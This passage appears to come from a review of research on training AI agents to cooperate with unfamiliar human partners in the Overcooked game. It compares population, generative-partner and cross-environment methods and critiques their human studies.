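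The entropy of the mean is also 0.69 if every partner chooses between the two actions with equal probability at that spot, so the bonus cannot distinguish such a population from one with two firm conventions. At the highest weights Zhao and colleagues tried, the entropy in Counter Circuit reached 1.79, the value for choosing among the six actions at random. They used a much smaller weight in most kitchens, where the entropy changed little.

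Zhao and colleagues' second change was to make the new agent play more often with difficult partners. An agent that maximises its average score can neglect a difficult partner and collect its points with easy ones. They therefore ranked the partners from easiest to most difficult and drew each with a probability proportional to the cube of its rank, which pushes the agent towards a good score with its worst partner. They trained five partners and kept three versions of each, as in fictitious co-play. With 15 partners, the most difficult one would appear in about 23% of games and the easiest almost never.

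The researchers derive a guarantee from this. Suppose the agent earns at least C with every partner, and suppose there is one partner for whom, in every state, the person's probability of taking each action is within a fraction ε of the partner's. Over T steps, the agent then earns more than C(1 − ε)^T with that person. This guarantee is very weak in practice. In a game of 400 steps, even if a partner matches the person to within 1%, the guaranteed minimum is less than 2% of C.

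In tests with a human proxy, the agent outscored fictitious co-play in all five kitchens, and removing either the entropy bonus or the ranking lowered its scores. But Zhao and colleagues gave fictitious co-play only 10 seeds, and in tests by Strouse and colleagues its scores were still rising at that size. The comparison supports the claim that the entropy bonus makes a small population more effective, but it doesn't show that the bonus beats fictitious co-play at full size.

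Zhao and colleagues also recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play with the agents, but do not report how many. On average across the kitchens, people scored higher with the entropy-trained agent than with the fictitious co-play agent, and about as high as two people playing together. Zhao and colleagues reused the 2019 scores for self-play and population-based training, so those comparisons involve different groups of people recruited at different times.

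### Partners that clash, and a safeguard against sabotage

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines two conventions as different only if partners who follow them score badly together. A measure based on actions would count two cooks as diverse if they divided the work in the same way but walked different routes, even though either could replace the other. The paper's method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another, starting with one from ordinary self-play. Training rewards each later convention for its self-play score and penalizes it for its cross-play score with the most compatible earlier convention.

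Suppose the population already has a convention of walking clockwise, and the penalty is half the cross-play score (the scores here are invented). A second clockwise convention, even one with a slightly different route, scores 100 with itself and 100 with the first, so its total is 100 − 50 = 50. An anticlockwise convention scores 100 with itself and 20 with the first, so its total is 100 − 10 = 90, and training favours it.

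The penalty can also train a partner to spoil the game on purpose, since this lowers its cross-play score. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook who begins by putting a plate in a strange place. A copy of that cook picks the plate up, and the two go on to make soup. If the plate stays where it is, the partner is not a copy, and the cook stops cooperating. This signal, which the researchers call a handshake, barely lowers the self-play score. The resulting partner looks different from the others even though it may make soup in exactly the same way, and no person would behave like that.

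CoMeDi's safeguard, mixed-play, removes the information on which sabotage depends. Each mixed-play game starts with a phase of random length in which the program picks every action from either the new convention or the old one. After that, the new convention controls both players and earns a positive reward for good play. An untouched plate may now come from one of these games, in which sabotage would cost points. With π for the new convention, π* for its best match among the old ones and M for the score in the second phase of mixed-play, training maximises

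J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β M.

The researchers tested the safeguard in a small game where two players on a line of five positions try to land on the same spot, and stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. When β was 0, a player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games. When β was 0.5, no player did, and the second convention earned the maximum score when both players used it. When β was 1, the second convention matched the first in 24% of games, so making the safeguard too strong removes some of the variety.

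For the user study, Sarkar and colleagues trained eight conventions and then one agent that learned all of them. The agent trained in self-play while also learning to imitate each convention, whereas in fictitious co-play it would have practised with the eight as partners.

Twenty-five people recruited through Prolific played 40-second games with four agents in two kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the average scores were:

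| Partner | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| An expert human | 3.25 |
| Cross-play penalty without the safeguard | 2.48 |
| Partners trained to differ in their actions | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 2.08 |

CoMeDi beat the other three agents (p < .001) and came first on every survey question. Its lead over the expert human was narrower (p = .045). A 40-second game in a cramped loop gives a fast and accurate program an advantage that has little to do with teamwork, so the result does not show that CoMeDi is generally better at cooperating than a human expert.

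The CoMeDi agent's advantage over the other agents with people may also come partly from being a better cook in general. When paired with a copy of itself in the same kitchen, it served 5.36 dishes on average, compared with 3.06 for the agent without the safeguard and 3.47 for the self-play agent. Sarkar and colleagues did not include fictitious co-play in their study, so the results do not show whether partners with clashing conventions are better for training than partners taken from different seeds and saved versions.

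To compare people's habits with the eight conventions, the researchers trained a classifier to match 5,000 situations from the recorded games to conventions. It found a clear match for 2,349 of them, and half of those matched the first convention, which came from plain self-play. Twenty of the 25 people followed that convention most often, three followed the eighth and two the third, though nobody kept to a single convention throughout. Three of the eight were never the best match for anything people did. Forcing partners to clash therefore produced some conventions that people use and others that nobody in this small group used.

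### Blocked states and written descriptions

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train competent partners that each have a situation to avoid. The training program picks a situation from earlier games, such as a cook standing in a certain corner, and subtracts more points from a partner the closer it comes to that situation. The partner still earns points for making soup, so it looks for another way to do it. One network can play a great many such partners when given different situations to avoid.

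Blocking an essential situation, such as picking up a plate, would make a partner useless. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much expected reward the partner loses when a situation is blocked. They choose which situations to block almost at random early in training, and later favour those that reduce the reward only slightly when blocked. The agent that will eventually play with people is never told what is blocked. It trains with copies of itself and with the restricted partners, in equal proportions.

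In cross-play in Coordination Ring, agents trained this way averaged 316 points, compared with 166 for fictitious co-play with 30 partners, 143 for the entropy method and 41 for self-play. In Counter Circuit, the new method scored 168. Its score fell to 38 without the restricted partners and to 69 without the self-play partners, so practice with awkward partners alone was evidently not enough. The researchers tuned the penalty's strength and the number of blocked situations separately for each kitchen, which may have widened the method's lead.

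Forty people then tested seven methods in five kitchens, playing 35 one-minute games each. The competing methods included GAMMA, which samples its partners from a model of recorded play. Participants did not know which agent they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order. State blocking gave the highest scores in all five kitchens (p < .001). It also led to the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings for the statement that person and agent "coordinated well as a team" (both p < .01). The collision figure partly reflects the score, because a pair that delivers more soup with the same number of collisions has fewer collisions per delivery. The ratings are more independent evidence that the games felt smoother.

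Another approach, *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), starts by having a language model describe many ways of playing a game, for example a cook who only carries onions to the pots. The model then selects the best descriptions and writes each one as a short computer program that can play the game. A second model checks sample games to judge whether the program behaves as described, and if it doesn't, a third suggests corrections. The idea is that descriptions in words capture differences in strategy that people would recognise and leave out differences in how the players move.

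Teiletche and colleagues tested the agents with scripted programs, not people. They wrote these programs in advance without a language model and did not show their descriptions to the models that produced the training partners. Across four games, agents trained with the PopGen partners had the highest average scores. In Overcooked, these agents divided their work almost evenly among loading pots, starting them, scooping soup and serving it, whereas the CoMeDi agent spent 68% of its effort carrying onions.

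The researchers also looked at each agent's score with the partner it handled worst. In Overcooked, this score was 31.2 for PopGen, 11.2 for CoMeDi, 2.3 for the entropy method and 0 for both fictitious co-play and self-play. But PopGen's score varied so much between the five training runs (standard deviation 44.6) that one or two good runs probably account for most of the average, and the agent must have scored little in the others. In a game where two players have to meet at one of four landmarks, PopGen and CoMeDi were nearly equal, at 1.41 and 1.40.

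Teiletche and colleagues report that larger populations contained more varied descriptions and improved this worst-case score. Strouse and colleagues had found that average deliveries with one human clone stopped increasing at about 32 seeds. Both results can hold because an average can level off while rare partners still cause trouble. Further self-play seeds may also repeat strategies already in the set, whereas researchers can ask a language model for something new.

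### Whether variety is enough

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that no population of simulated partners can cover everything people might do, and that the gap grows with the size of the team. A robot working with two people, for example, has to adapt to each person and to whatever the two have worked out between themselves. They also warn that an agent trained to get along with everybody may cope with all partners but do little to maintain a good way of working once the team has found one.

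Influence-based team steering keeps the entropy bonus for unusual actions and adds two rewards. One is for agents that create openings for their teammates. At each moment, the program identifies the action that would change the kitchen most, such as putting an onion in a pot. It then predicts how likely a teammate is to take that action within the next few steps, with and without the agent's latest action as input. If setting an onion on the counter raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent gets a bonus of 0.3. Rewarding handovers directly had worked badly because agents passed the same object back and forth without making progress.

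The other reward steers the final agent towards good teamwork. A second network looks at the recent moves of the whole team and estimates how closely they resemble each team in the training set. If p(m) is the resemblance to team m, and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1, the current play has quality

Q = Σ_m p(m) S(m).

The agent earns a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps. For example, a training set might contain one strong team, scoring 0.9, and one weak team, scoring 0.2. If the resemblance to the strong team rises from 30% to 60%, Q rises from 0.41 to 0.62, and the bonus is 0.21 before weighting.

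Sheng and Paleja tested the method with simulated partners in teams of two and three, then recorded 90 games with 30 people in teams of two humans and one agent. They report better team performance than with methods that rely on diverse partners. This supports adding a reward for teamwork to a varied population, but it does not show that a more varied population would have failed. In one of their three-player kitchens, ordinary training struggled to discover even a simple assembly line. The extra rewards may have helped there mainly by teaching the agents to make soup together in the first place, before they played with unfamiliar partners.

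## Training partners generated from recorded play, including human play

A fixed set of simulated partners prepares an agent only for the styles of play in that set. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead fitted a model to recorded games and used it to generate a new partner for every training episode. Their method, GAMMA, can use recordings of simulated partners, of people, or of both, so it allows a fairly direct test of how much human recordings help an agent that already trains with varied simulated partners. In a study with 80 people, adding human recordings raised the average score by 12% in one kitchen and by 5% in another, though the smaller gain may be due to chance.

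### How recordings become new partners

The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a recording of one player into 16 numbers that describe the player's style. The decoder predicts the player's next action from this style vector and what the player has seen and done so far.

Behaviour cloning also predicts the next action, but a simple clone can't distinguish between players. If half the recorded players walk clockwise round the counter and half anticlockwise, the clone learns a mixture and may turn round halfway. A decoder can use the style vector to keep to one direction for the whole game. During training, the vector's 16 numbers come to encode whatever differences between players help predict their actions, without anyone assigning the numbers meanings.

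Let τ be a recorded game, a_t the player's action at step t, and h_t the player's history up to that step. The encoder doesn't give a single style vector z but a range of likely ones, q(z | τ), described by a mean and a spread. Training maximises

E_{z∼q(z|τ)} [ Σ_t ln p(a_t | z, h_t) ] − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The sum rewards the decoder for giving high probabilities to the actions the player took. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's range lies from N(0, I), a standard bell curve around zero for each of the 16 numbers. The weight β sets how strongly this distance is penalized. Without the penalty, the encoder could place the recordings far apart, and a vector between two of them might decode into nonsense. The penalty gathers the recordings around zero, so a vector drawn from there is more likely to give a plausible player.

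To make a partner, the training program draws a vector z of 16 numbers from N(0, I) and passes it to the decoder, which controls the partner for one episode. A vector between those of a slow cook and a fast one might produce a medium-speed cook whom nobody recorded. The agent, C, learns by reinforcement learning, as in fictitious co-play, rather than by imitating the recordings. It is trained to achieve a high average of J(C, P_z), where P_z is the partner with style z.

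### Generated partners against the populations they came from

Liang and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of simulated population: fictitious co-play, the entropy method of Zhao and colleagues, and CoMeDi, which searches for incompatible conventions. For each population, they recorded 100,000 games between its members and fitted an autoencoder to those games. They then trained one agent with the population itself and another with partners generated by the autoencoder.

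The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific for one-minute games in two kitchens. One was Counter Circuit. The other, Multi-strategy Counter, has a similar layout but offers tomatoes as well as onions, and a cook who adds the wrong ingredient can ruin the soup. The partners were nine different agents in random order. With the six agents that used only simulated play, people earned these average scores:

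| Population | Counter Circuit, population itself | Counter Circuit, generated partners | Multi-strategy Counter, population itself | Multi-strategy Counter, generated partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Entropy method | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |

Generated partners led to higher scores in all six comparisons, and every gain was significant except the one for the entropy method in Counter Circuit (p = .64). The gains for fictitious co-play are the most striking, but the population had eight seeds, while Strouse and colleagues used 32.

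The published p-values are hard to believe. Liang and colleagues report a value of about 10⁻¹¹³ for one pair of agents, although each person played roughly one game with each agent. Score differences of this size could not produce such a small p-value from 80 scores per agent, so the calculation probably treated many related measurements as independent. The standard errors may be too small for the same reason.

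The model also depends heavily on its recordings. CoMeDi's population never learned to use tomatoes. Liang and colleagues explain that an onion cook and a tomato cook playing together can leave the game in an unrecoverable state, and CoMeDi's training discourages a population that includes both. The partners generated from these recordings ignored tomatoes too. That is why both scores in that row of the table are so low for Multi-strategy Counter.

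Participants described the agents trained without generated partners as erratic, for instance because they moved onions around for no visible reason. Liang and colleagues suspect that people had led these agents into situations outside their training. The participants' comments fit the explanation that Gessler and colleagues gave for failures in Overcooked. As with the human clone in 2019, the benefit of training with generated partners may come from the partners' styles or merely from the decoder's mistakes, which take the agent into more varied states.

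### Searching for the styles an agent handles badly

Drawing styles at random wastes training time on partners the agent already plays well with. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) added a search for difficult partners. In its method, GOAT, a small network called the adversary turns a random vector into a style vector, and the decoder plays the resulting partner. The adversary gets a reward when the agent does badly with that partner, and the agent trains with the partners the adversary finds.

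An adversary rewarded simply for low scores would look for useless partners. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore reward it for regret, the gap between what a partner P achieves with a copy of itself and what it achieves with the agent C:

regret = J(P, P) − J(P, C).

In an invented example, one partner earns 80 with its copy but 20 with the agent, so the regret is 60. A second partner stands in a corner and earns nothing with its copy, while the agent earns 15 beside it by working alone, so the regret is −15. The second partner gives the lowest score, but a search for high regret selects the first, a competent partner that the agent has not yet learned to work with. Once the agent improves with that partner, the regret falls and the search can move on to others.

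The decoder's weights stay fixed. If the adversary could change them, it might produce saboteurs like the cooks with secret handshakes that Sarkar and colleagues described. With a fixed decoder, it can only select among styles that the model learned from cooperative games. A penalty and hard limits also keep it close to the region where the model has learned to generate partners.

Keeping the decoder fixed does not guarantee useful partners. Chaudhary and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized the score instead of maximizing regret. It mostly chose partners from one small region of the style space, including one that stood still in a corner. The agent trained with this adversary scored lower with a human proxy in Multi-strategy Counter than the agent trained with the regret-maximizing one.

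Regret, too, can miss partners that the agent handles badly, because it uses a partner's score with its own copy to estimate the best possible score. Two cooks who both fill pots and never serve score nothing together, though either might do very well with an agent that serves. The regret for such a cook is zero or negative even if the agent works badly with it, so the search does not favour it. Some people probably specialise in this way.

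For the human study, 40 people recruited through Prolific each played six games, each with a different agent. The kitchens were again Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's scores did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA (p = .35) or of the entropy method alone (p = 1.0). In Multi-strategy Counter, people scored 38% higher with GOAT than with the previous best method, and GOAT did significantly better than every other agent, including GAMMA.

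Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the agents tied in Counter Circuit because all three were close to the best possible performance. Liang and colleagues' earlier study gives some reason to doubt this, since a version of GAMMA that used human recordings scored about 10 points more in that kitchen than the version without them. The p-values again look too small for a study of 40 participants, with one near 10⁻¹⁸⁰. The 38% lead is still large enough to take seriously, but it comes from a single kitchen.

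### Identifying the partner's style during play

Agents trained with GAMMA don't receive their partner's style vector. They have a memory, so they can adjust to what a partner does, but the training doesn't require them to work out its style. When Liang and colleagues gave an agent the vector, the agent learned faster at first and then got worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the encoder.

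TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), gives the agent a simpler description of its partner. It also fits an autoencoder to games between simulated partners, then groups their playing styles into clusters, 11 in one kitchen. In each training episode, the partner comes from one of the clusters, and the agent is told which one through an adjustment to its preferences among actions. The agent learns a suitable response to each cluster.

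A person doesn't come with a cluster number, so the agent has to estimate it. At every step, the decoder predicts the person's next action once for each cluster, and the clusters that predict well gain weight. If p_c is the probability that cluster c gave to the action the person actually took, the new weight of that cluster is

w_c ← (1 − α) · w_c p_c^η / Σ_k w_k p_k^η + α / K.

K is the number of clusters, and η sets how fast the weights react. The researchers used η = 0.2 and α = 0.4. If one cluster gave the action a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.4, the first cluster's weight rises about 15% relative to the second's, before the adjustment by α. The agent then responds to whichever cluster has the most weight.

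The term α / K matters when people change their minds. It divides a share of the total weight equally among all clusters, so with 11 clusters none can fall below about 3.6%. Without this minimum, if a person filled pots for two minutes and then started serving, the cluster for serving might have almost no weight and would take a long time to recover. The researchers tested this by replacing a simulated partner halfway through a game. The version without the minimum failed to adjust to the new partner and earned less in the second half.

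The human study used a more demanding version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations, order deadlines and bonuses for quick delivery. Each of the 119 participants played in one of three kitchens, for four minutes with each of three agents in random order: TALENTS, GAMMA, and an agent trained directly with the same simulated population. None of the agents had trained on recordings of human play. The researchers also slowed the agents to a human pace, removing the speed advantage that Overcooked programs usually have over people.

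Teams scored higher with TALENTS than with either of the other agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003 overall; p < .05 for each comparison). People also trusted TALENTS more than the agent trained directly with the population, and rated its teamwork as more fluent. Its advantage over GAMMA is clearer for scores than for these ratings, because the researchers don't report detailed tests comparing the two on fluency or trust. The degrees of freedom suggest that, after the researchers removed inactive players and people who failed attention checks, about 85 people remained in the analysis of scores and a little over 60 in the analysis of ratings.

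An agent has more time to recognise a style in four minutes than in the one-minute games of the GAMMA study, so the advantage might shrink in short encounters. Unlike GAMMA, TALENTS also concentrates training on clusters with which the agent does poorly and gives the agent the cluster number. The result with people therefore supports the combination of these features rather than style tracking alone.

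In tests with unfamiliar simulated partners, TALENTS had one clear weakness, a version of Forced Coordination in which it averaged 57 points, compared with 79 for the agent trained directly with the population. The researchers blame unskilled generated partners, because the agent rarely earned anything with them and so had little to learn from. The training program made this worse by choosing difficult partners more often. The researchers also acknowledge that the agent can adapt only to people whose play resembles something in the recordings.

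### Learning from earlier rounds with the same person

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, used a record of previous games instead of style vectors. Their Coordination Transformer is a small version of the network design behind GPT-2, an early language model. It predicts the action an ideal teammate would take from the current situation and up to five previous games with the same partner. The record is empty in the first game. The network's weights don't change during use, so all of its adaptation comes from the growing record.

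Wang and colleagues created the training data with 36 pairs of simulated agents. In each pair, one agent had a particular preference, such as avoiding plates, and the other had learned to work well with it. The transformer learned to use samples of a pair's games to predict the second agent's action in a situation. The researchers drew that situation separately from the samples, so the network had to work out the partner's habits from the games and could not simply continue a recorded sequence.

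With simulated partners, the transformer's scores rose over roughly the first 15 games. When Wang and colleagues suddenly swapped its partner, it took one to six games to reach its usual score with the new one. Using more past games did not always help. In Coordination Ring, the average score was 33.9 with one past game, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven, perhaps because old games no longer described how the pair played.

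Thirty-six people then played eight short rounds with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. They didn't know which method controlled which agent, and the order was random.

| Agent | Average score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Times chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Transformer | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| Entropy method | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Imitation of simulated teammates | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
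| Partners with hidden preferences | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

Half of the participants preferred the transformer, twice the share expected from random choice. The evidence that it scored higher is weaker, because its average has a margin of ±9.5, the entropy method's has a margin of ±5.1, and Wang and colleagues give no significance test for the difference. The third agent in the table learned by behaviour cloning from simulated agents, so its score does not show how useful human recordings are.

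People also adapt over eight rounds, and an average over all rounds cannot show how much of the improvement was theirs. Nine participants mentioned in their comments that the transformer adapted, compared with three to five for each of the other agents. But 13 made negative remarks about the transformer, compared with 11 about the entropy-trained agent, and several complained that the transformer blocked their way. Wang and colleagues compared the transformer with GAMMA only in simulation, where the two were about equal in the first game in Coordination Ring and the transformer was ahead in Counter Circuit.

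### How much human recordings still add

Liang and colleagues also tested a version of GAMMA that learned from human play, unlike the agents described so far in this section. They started with an autoencoder fitted to games from the entropy-trained population, then continued its training on a small set of human recordings. The set included the 2019 recordings of Counter Circuit and 38 new recordings of Multi-strategy Counter, which were about a third as long.

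The researchers used the same recordings to choose training partners. They passed the recordings through the encoder, calculated the average style vector, z̄, and drew partner styles from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I) during training. If people passed onions across the counter more often than simulated partners did, the mean would shift towards that habit, and more of the generated partners would have it. The variance stayed the same, so the agent still trained with varied partners.

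The 80 participants played with this agent, with two agents that relied on human recordings alone, and with the simulated-play agents described earlier. Their average scores allow a comparison within a single study:

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| A clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from human recordings only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated from simulated play only | 81.1 | 88.3 |
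| Generated from simulated play and human recordings | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Adding human recordings to simulated play raised the score by 10.0 points in Counter Circuit and 4.8 in Multi-strategy Counter. Liang and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. If their standard errors are correct and the averages are independent, the gain in Counter Circuit is 2.8 standard errors, which would be unlikely by chance. The gain in Multi-strategy Counter is only 1.2 standard errors, which could plausibly be chance. The agents with human data also trained for 150 million steps, according to the paper, compared with 100 million for the others, so extra training may account for part of the gain.

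Training with human recordings alone produced very uneven results. In Counter Circuit, the clone-trained agent scored far below the agent trained directly with the entropy population, which averaged 76.2. In Multi-strategy Counter, the clone-trained agent scored higher, at 85.3 against 64.0. People there have to settle on a recipe, and a clone can pick up their usual choices, whereas a simulated population has to discover the recipes by itself. Generating partners from the simulated population closed this gap without human data. The agents trained there with the clone, with simulated play, and with both scored too close together to rank with confidence.

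Earlier tests suggest that human data help more when the simulated population is weaker. Liang and colleagues, who now label these results outdated, used partners generated from fictitious co-play, again with only eight seeds. Adding human recordings raised the score from 77.8 to 82.8 in Counter Circuit and from 74.4 to 103.8 in Multi-strategy Counter. The clone-trained agent scored 97.7 in Multi-strategy Counter, so the human recordings evidently contained something that the simulated games lacked.

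In the same round, the version that scored 103.8 in Multi-strategy Counter had only its decoder adjusted to human play. When the researchers also adjusted the encoder, the score fell to 34.1. They had just 11 training recordings for that kitchen at the time, and they believe the model had fitted those few games too closely. A stronger KL penalty later largely solved the problem.

Chaudhary and colleagues trained an agent without human data, and it scored significantly higher than a clone-trained agent in both kitchens, including the one where clones had done well before. A good search through simulated styles can therefore outperform training with a single human clone. But they did not include the version of GAMMA that combines simulated and human play, which had scored highest in the earlier study. None of these studies tested whether human recordings would still improve an agent trained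 with their search, or one that tracks its partner's style like TALENTS.

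## Training in many kitchens instead of with many partners

The methods described so far vary the partner and keep the kitchen the same. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained agents purely in self-play, in kitchens that kept changing. People scored higher with these agents than with fictitious co-play agents that had practised in the kitchens used for the test. This result is unexpected if self-play agents fail with strangers because of private conventions, since an agent and its copy can share such conventions in many kitchens as easily as in one.

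### How much of the failure comes from unfamiliar states

The result is less puzzling if private conventions are only part of the reason agents cooperate poorly with new partners. Gessler and colleagues had closed much of the gap between self-play and cross-play by starting training games from situations that other pairs of agents had reached. In each of ten rounds, they let all pairs of their ten agents play together, saved every tenth state, and then trained each agent with its own copy from randomly chosen saved states. The agents got the same total amount of training as in ordinary self-play, so extra practice does not explain the improvement.

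In the ring-shaped kitchen, the scores themselves fit their explanation better than the remaining 60% of the gap suggests. The extra states also raised the agents' self-play score from 214 to 269, because some of the agents found a faster way to work. Agents from separate runs then earned 198 together, with no pair failing completely any more. That is close to the 214 that ordinary self-play agents earn with their own copies.

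The saved states came from the same ten agents that later served as test partners. This makes the experiment more a diagnosis than a usable training method, because a robot maker can't collect situations in advance from the homes of future customers. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the two causes, because an agent that starts halfway along another pair's anticlockwise route practises going anticlockwise, which may weaken its own habit of going clockwise.

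Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens for OvercookedV2, a version of the game, to find out where wider experience stops helping. Players see only the area around them, the recipe changes, and in some kitchens only one player can see which recipe to cook. Players can lose points for wrong dishes. The table shows average scores in the simpler version of each type of kitchen.

| What the player who can't see the recipe has to go on | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, stranger | Extra states, own partner | Extra states, stranger |
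|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button that reveals the recipe for a small penalty | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Only whether a delivered dish was right | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| The ingredients that the other player puts in the pot | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

In the first two kitchens, self-play agents invented codes that strangers could not understand, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. The extra states barely helped there. They helped much more in the third kitchen, where an onion in the pot shows that the recipe contains onions, no matter who put it there. In a larger version of that kitchen, however, the score with strangers rose only from 40 to 60. Fictitious co-play, with a small population, did best with strangers in the button kitchen but averaged only 46 points.

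In the original five kitchens, both players see everything and there is one recipe, so an agent that knows what to do in every situation can usually manage without agreeing on a code with its partner. Most researchers who have tested agents with people have used these kitchens.

### One agent in ever-changing kitchens

Jha and colleagues call their method cross-environment cooperation. Let J(A, B; m) be the average reward of policies A and B in kitchen m. Fictitious co-play trains a policy C to maximise the average of J(C, B; m) over many partners B in one kitchen. Cross-environment cooperation trains C to maximise the average of J(C, C; m) over many kitchens m, always with a copy of itself as the partner.

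A program generates each kitchen, starting with only the walls of one of the five original kitchens. It places onions, plates, a pot and a serving counter where a player can reach them, then adds a second set of these objects. It also puts the players in random starting positions and rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees. The program can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The researchers excluded the five original kitchens from training by rejecting any generated kitchen with the same arrangement of objects. The agent had still practised between the same walls, so these five test kitchens were only partly new to it.

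Training in many kitchens might weaken conventions. An agent trained in a single kitchen can learn to walk to the third square from the left and press the button. In a generated kitchen, that square may contain a wall, so the agent needs a rule that refers to pots and onions. Separate training runs may arrive at similar rules because few rules work everywhere. Random placement also makes one route shorter in many kitchens, which gives two agents that have never trained together the same reason to choose it. But a rule such as "always walk clockwise" works in every kitchen, so varying the layout gives an agent no reason to unlearn it.

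Jha and colleagues first tried the idea in a small game on an empty grid. Two players earn points while they stand on different green squares, one above and one below where they start. Two self-play agents from different training runs may head for the same square. Fictitious co-play agents learned to take whichever square the partner left free, but failed when the squares moved. An agent trained with squares in random places scored 0.931 out of 1 with unfamiliar partners in the original arrangement, which it had never seen. An ideal player who always adapted to the partner would have scored 0.955.

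The researchers then added two pink squares, so that a pair could stand on either the green squares or the pink ones. The cross-environment agent's score with strangers fell to 0.404, still above fictitious co-play (0.251) and ordinary self-play (0.083). Agents that had settled on different colours would produce such a fall, although the task may also have become harder to learn. Jha and colleagues say that the effect of task complexity needs more study.

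### Results in unseen kitchens and with people

In Overcooked, every agent trained for 3 billion steps, which takes about five hours at the program's top speed of 10 million steps a minute. In cross-play in the five original kitchens, the cross-environment agents scored higher than agents trained with ordinary self-play, fictitious co-play, or E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which one of the two copies acts partly at random and an extra network predicts the partner's actions. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero.

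Jha and colleagues summarize the lesson on their project page as "Environment diversity > Partner diversity". The zero scores are weak support for it. An agent trained in only one kitchen can't cook in another, so the scores don't measure how well it works with unfamiliar partners. The cross-play scores in the original kitchens are better evidence, because the other agents had the advantage of training there.

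High cross-play scores could also mean that the cross-environment agents had all learned the same habits. To check, Jha and colleagues paired them with agents trained by the other methods. The cross-environment agents did about as well with these partners as the population-trained agents did. Records of where agents went in Counter Circuit, the kitchen with the long central counter, suggest why. One self-play agent had learned to circle clockwise and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled together. A cross-environment agent could work with either. It used more of the kitchen and spent most of its time near the pots, onions, plates and serving counter.

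Eighty people recruited through Prolific played short games of 200 steps, 40 people in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring, the narrow loop. They scored significantly higher with the cross-environment agent than with fictitious co-play (p < .001), but lower than with E3T. Yet they rated the cross-environment agent the most adaptive, the most consistent and the least frustrating, and they collided with it less often than with any other agent.

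Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent scored below E3T because it gives way so readily that the pair loses points when the person plays badly. E3T may also have had an advantage because it had trained in the test kitchens. However, a version of the researchers' agent that had practised there for a further 100 million steps also scored below E3T with people, so unfamiliarity with the kitchen is probably not the whole reason. This version received significantly better ratings than E3T (p < .01). The low number of collisions is harder to interpret than the ratings, because an agent that does less work will also bump into people less.

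After the extra practice, the specialised agents did worse in the 100 new kitchens than agents that had trained only on generated kitchens. A household robot that keeps learning in one home might similarly become less useful in another.

Training in varied kitchens does not automatically improve cooperation. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, had already introduced a test with new partners in unknown kitchens. According to Jha and colleagues, agents in that work coped poorly with new partners, and the generator could produce kitchens where cooperation was impossible. The choice of practice kitchens also matters. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) found that agents did better with a human proxy in all five original kitchens when the training program chose kitchens by the score earned in them instead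 of by regret, which Chaudhary and colleagues had found useful for choosing partners.

### Many kitchens and many partners together

Jha and colleagues got worse results when they added E3T's partly random partner to their varied kitchens. The cross-play score in the original kitchens dropped from 130.5 to 28.2, and during training the agent scored about half as much as one without the random partner. The researchers think that so much variation at once requires a larger network and longer training.

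Zhang and colleagues got the combination to work with a method they call cross-environment co-play, which is fictitious co-play with a changing kitchen. In the first stage, they trained eight agents separately by cross-environment cooperation. They set two aside for testing and kept an early, a middle and a late version of each of the other six, which gave 18 partners. In the second stage, they trained a new agent with these partners in generated kitchens, while keeping the partners' networks fixed.

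The new agent also has a second task, predicting the next state of the kitchen. A network with a memory compresses what the agent has seen so far into a list of numbers, z. One part of the network uses z to choose the agent's action, a. Another part uses z and a to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Training maximises

J − λL, where L is the average of −ln p(s′ | z, a).

J is the average reward over partners and kitchens, s′ is the state that actually follows, and λ sets the weight of the prediction task. To predict s′, the network has to anticipate what the partner will do. If the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, a correct prediction may have to show one more onion in the pot. The agent therefore practices predicting its partner's behavior at every step, even when nobody earns points, and the researchers don't have to label the partners.

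When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores fell clearly. They also found that a simple classifier could use z to tell whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and that it became more accurate as the game went on. The same classifier could not do this with the memory of an agent trained by cross-environment cooperation alone. With human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people reported.

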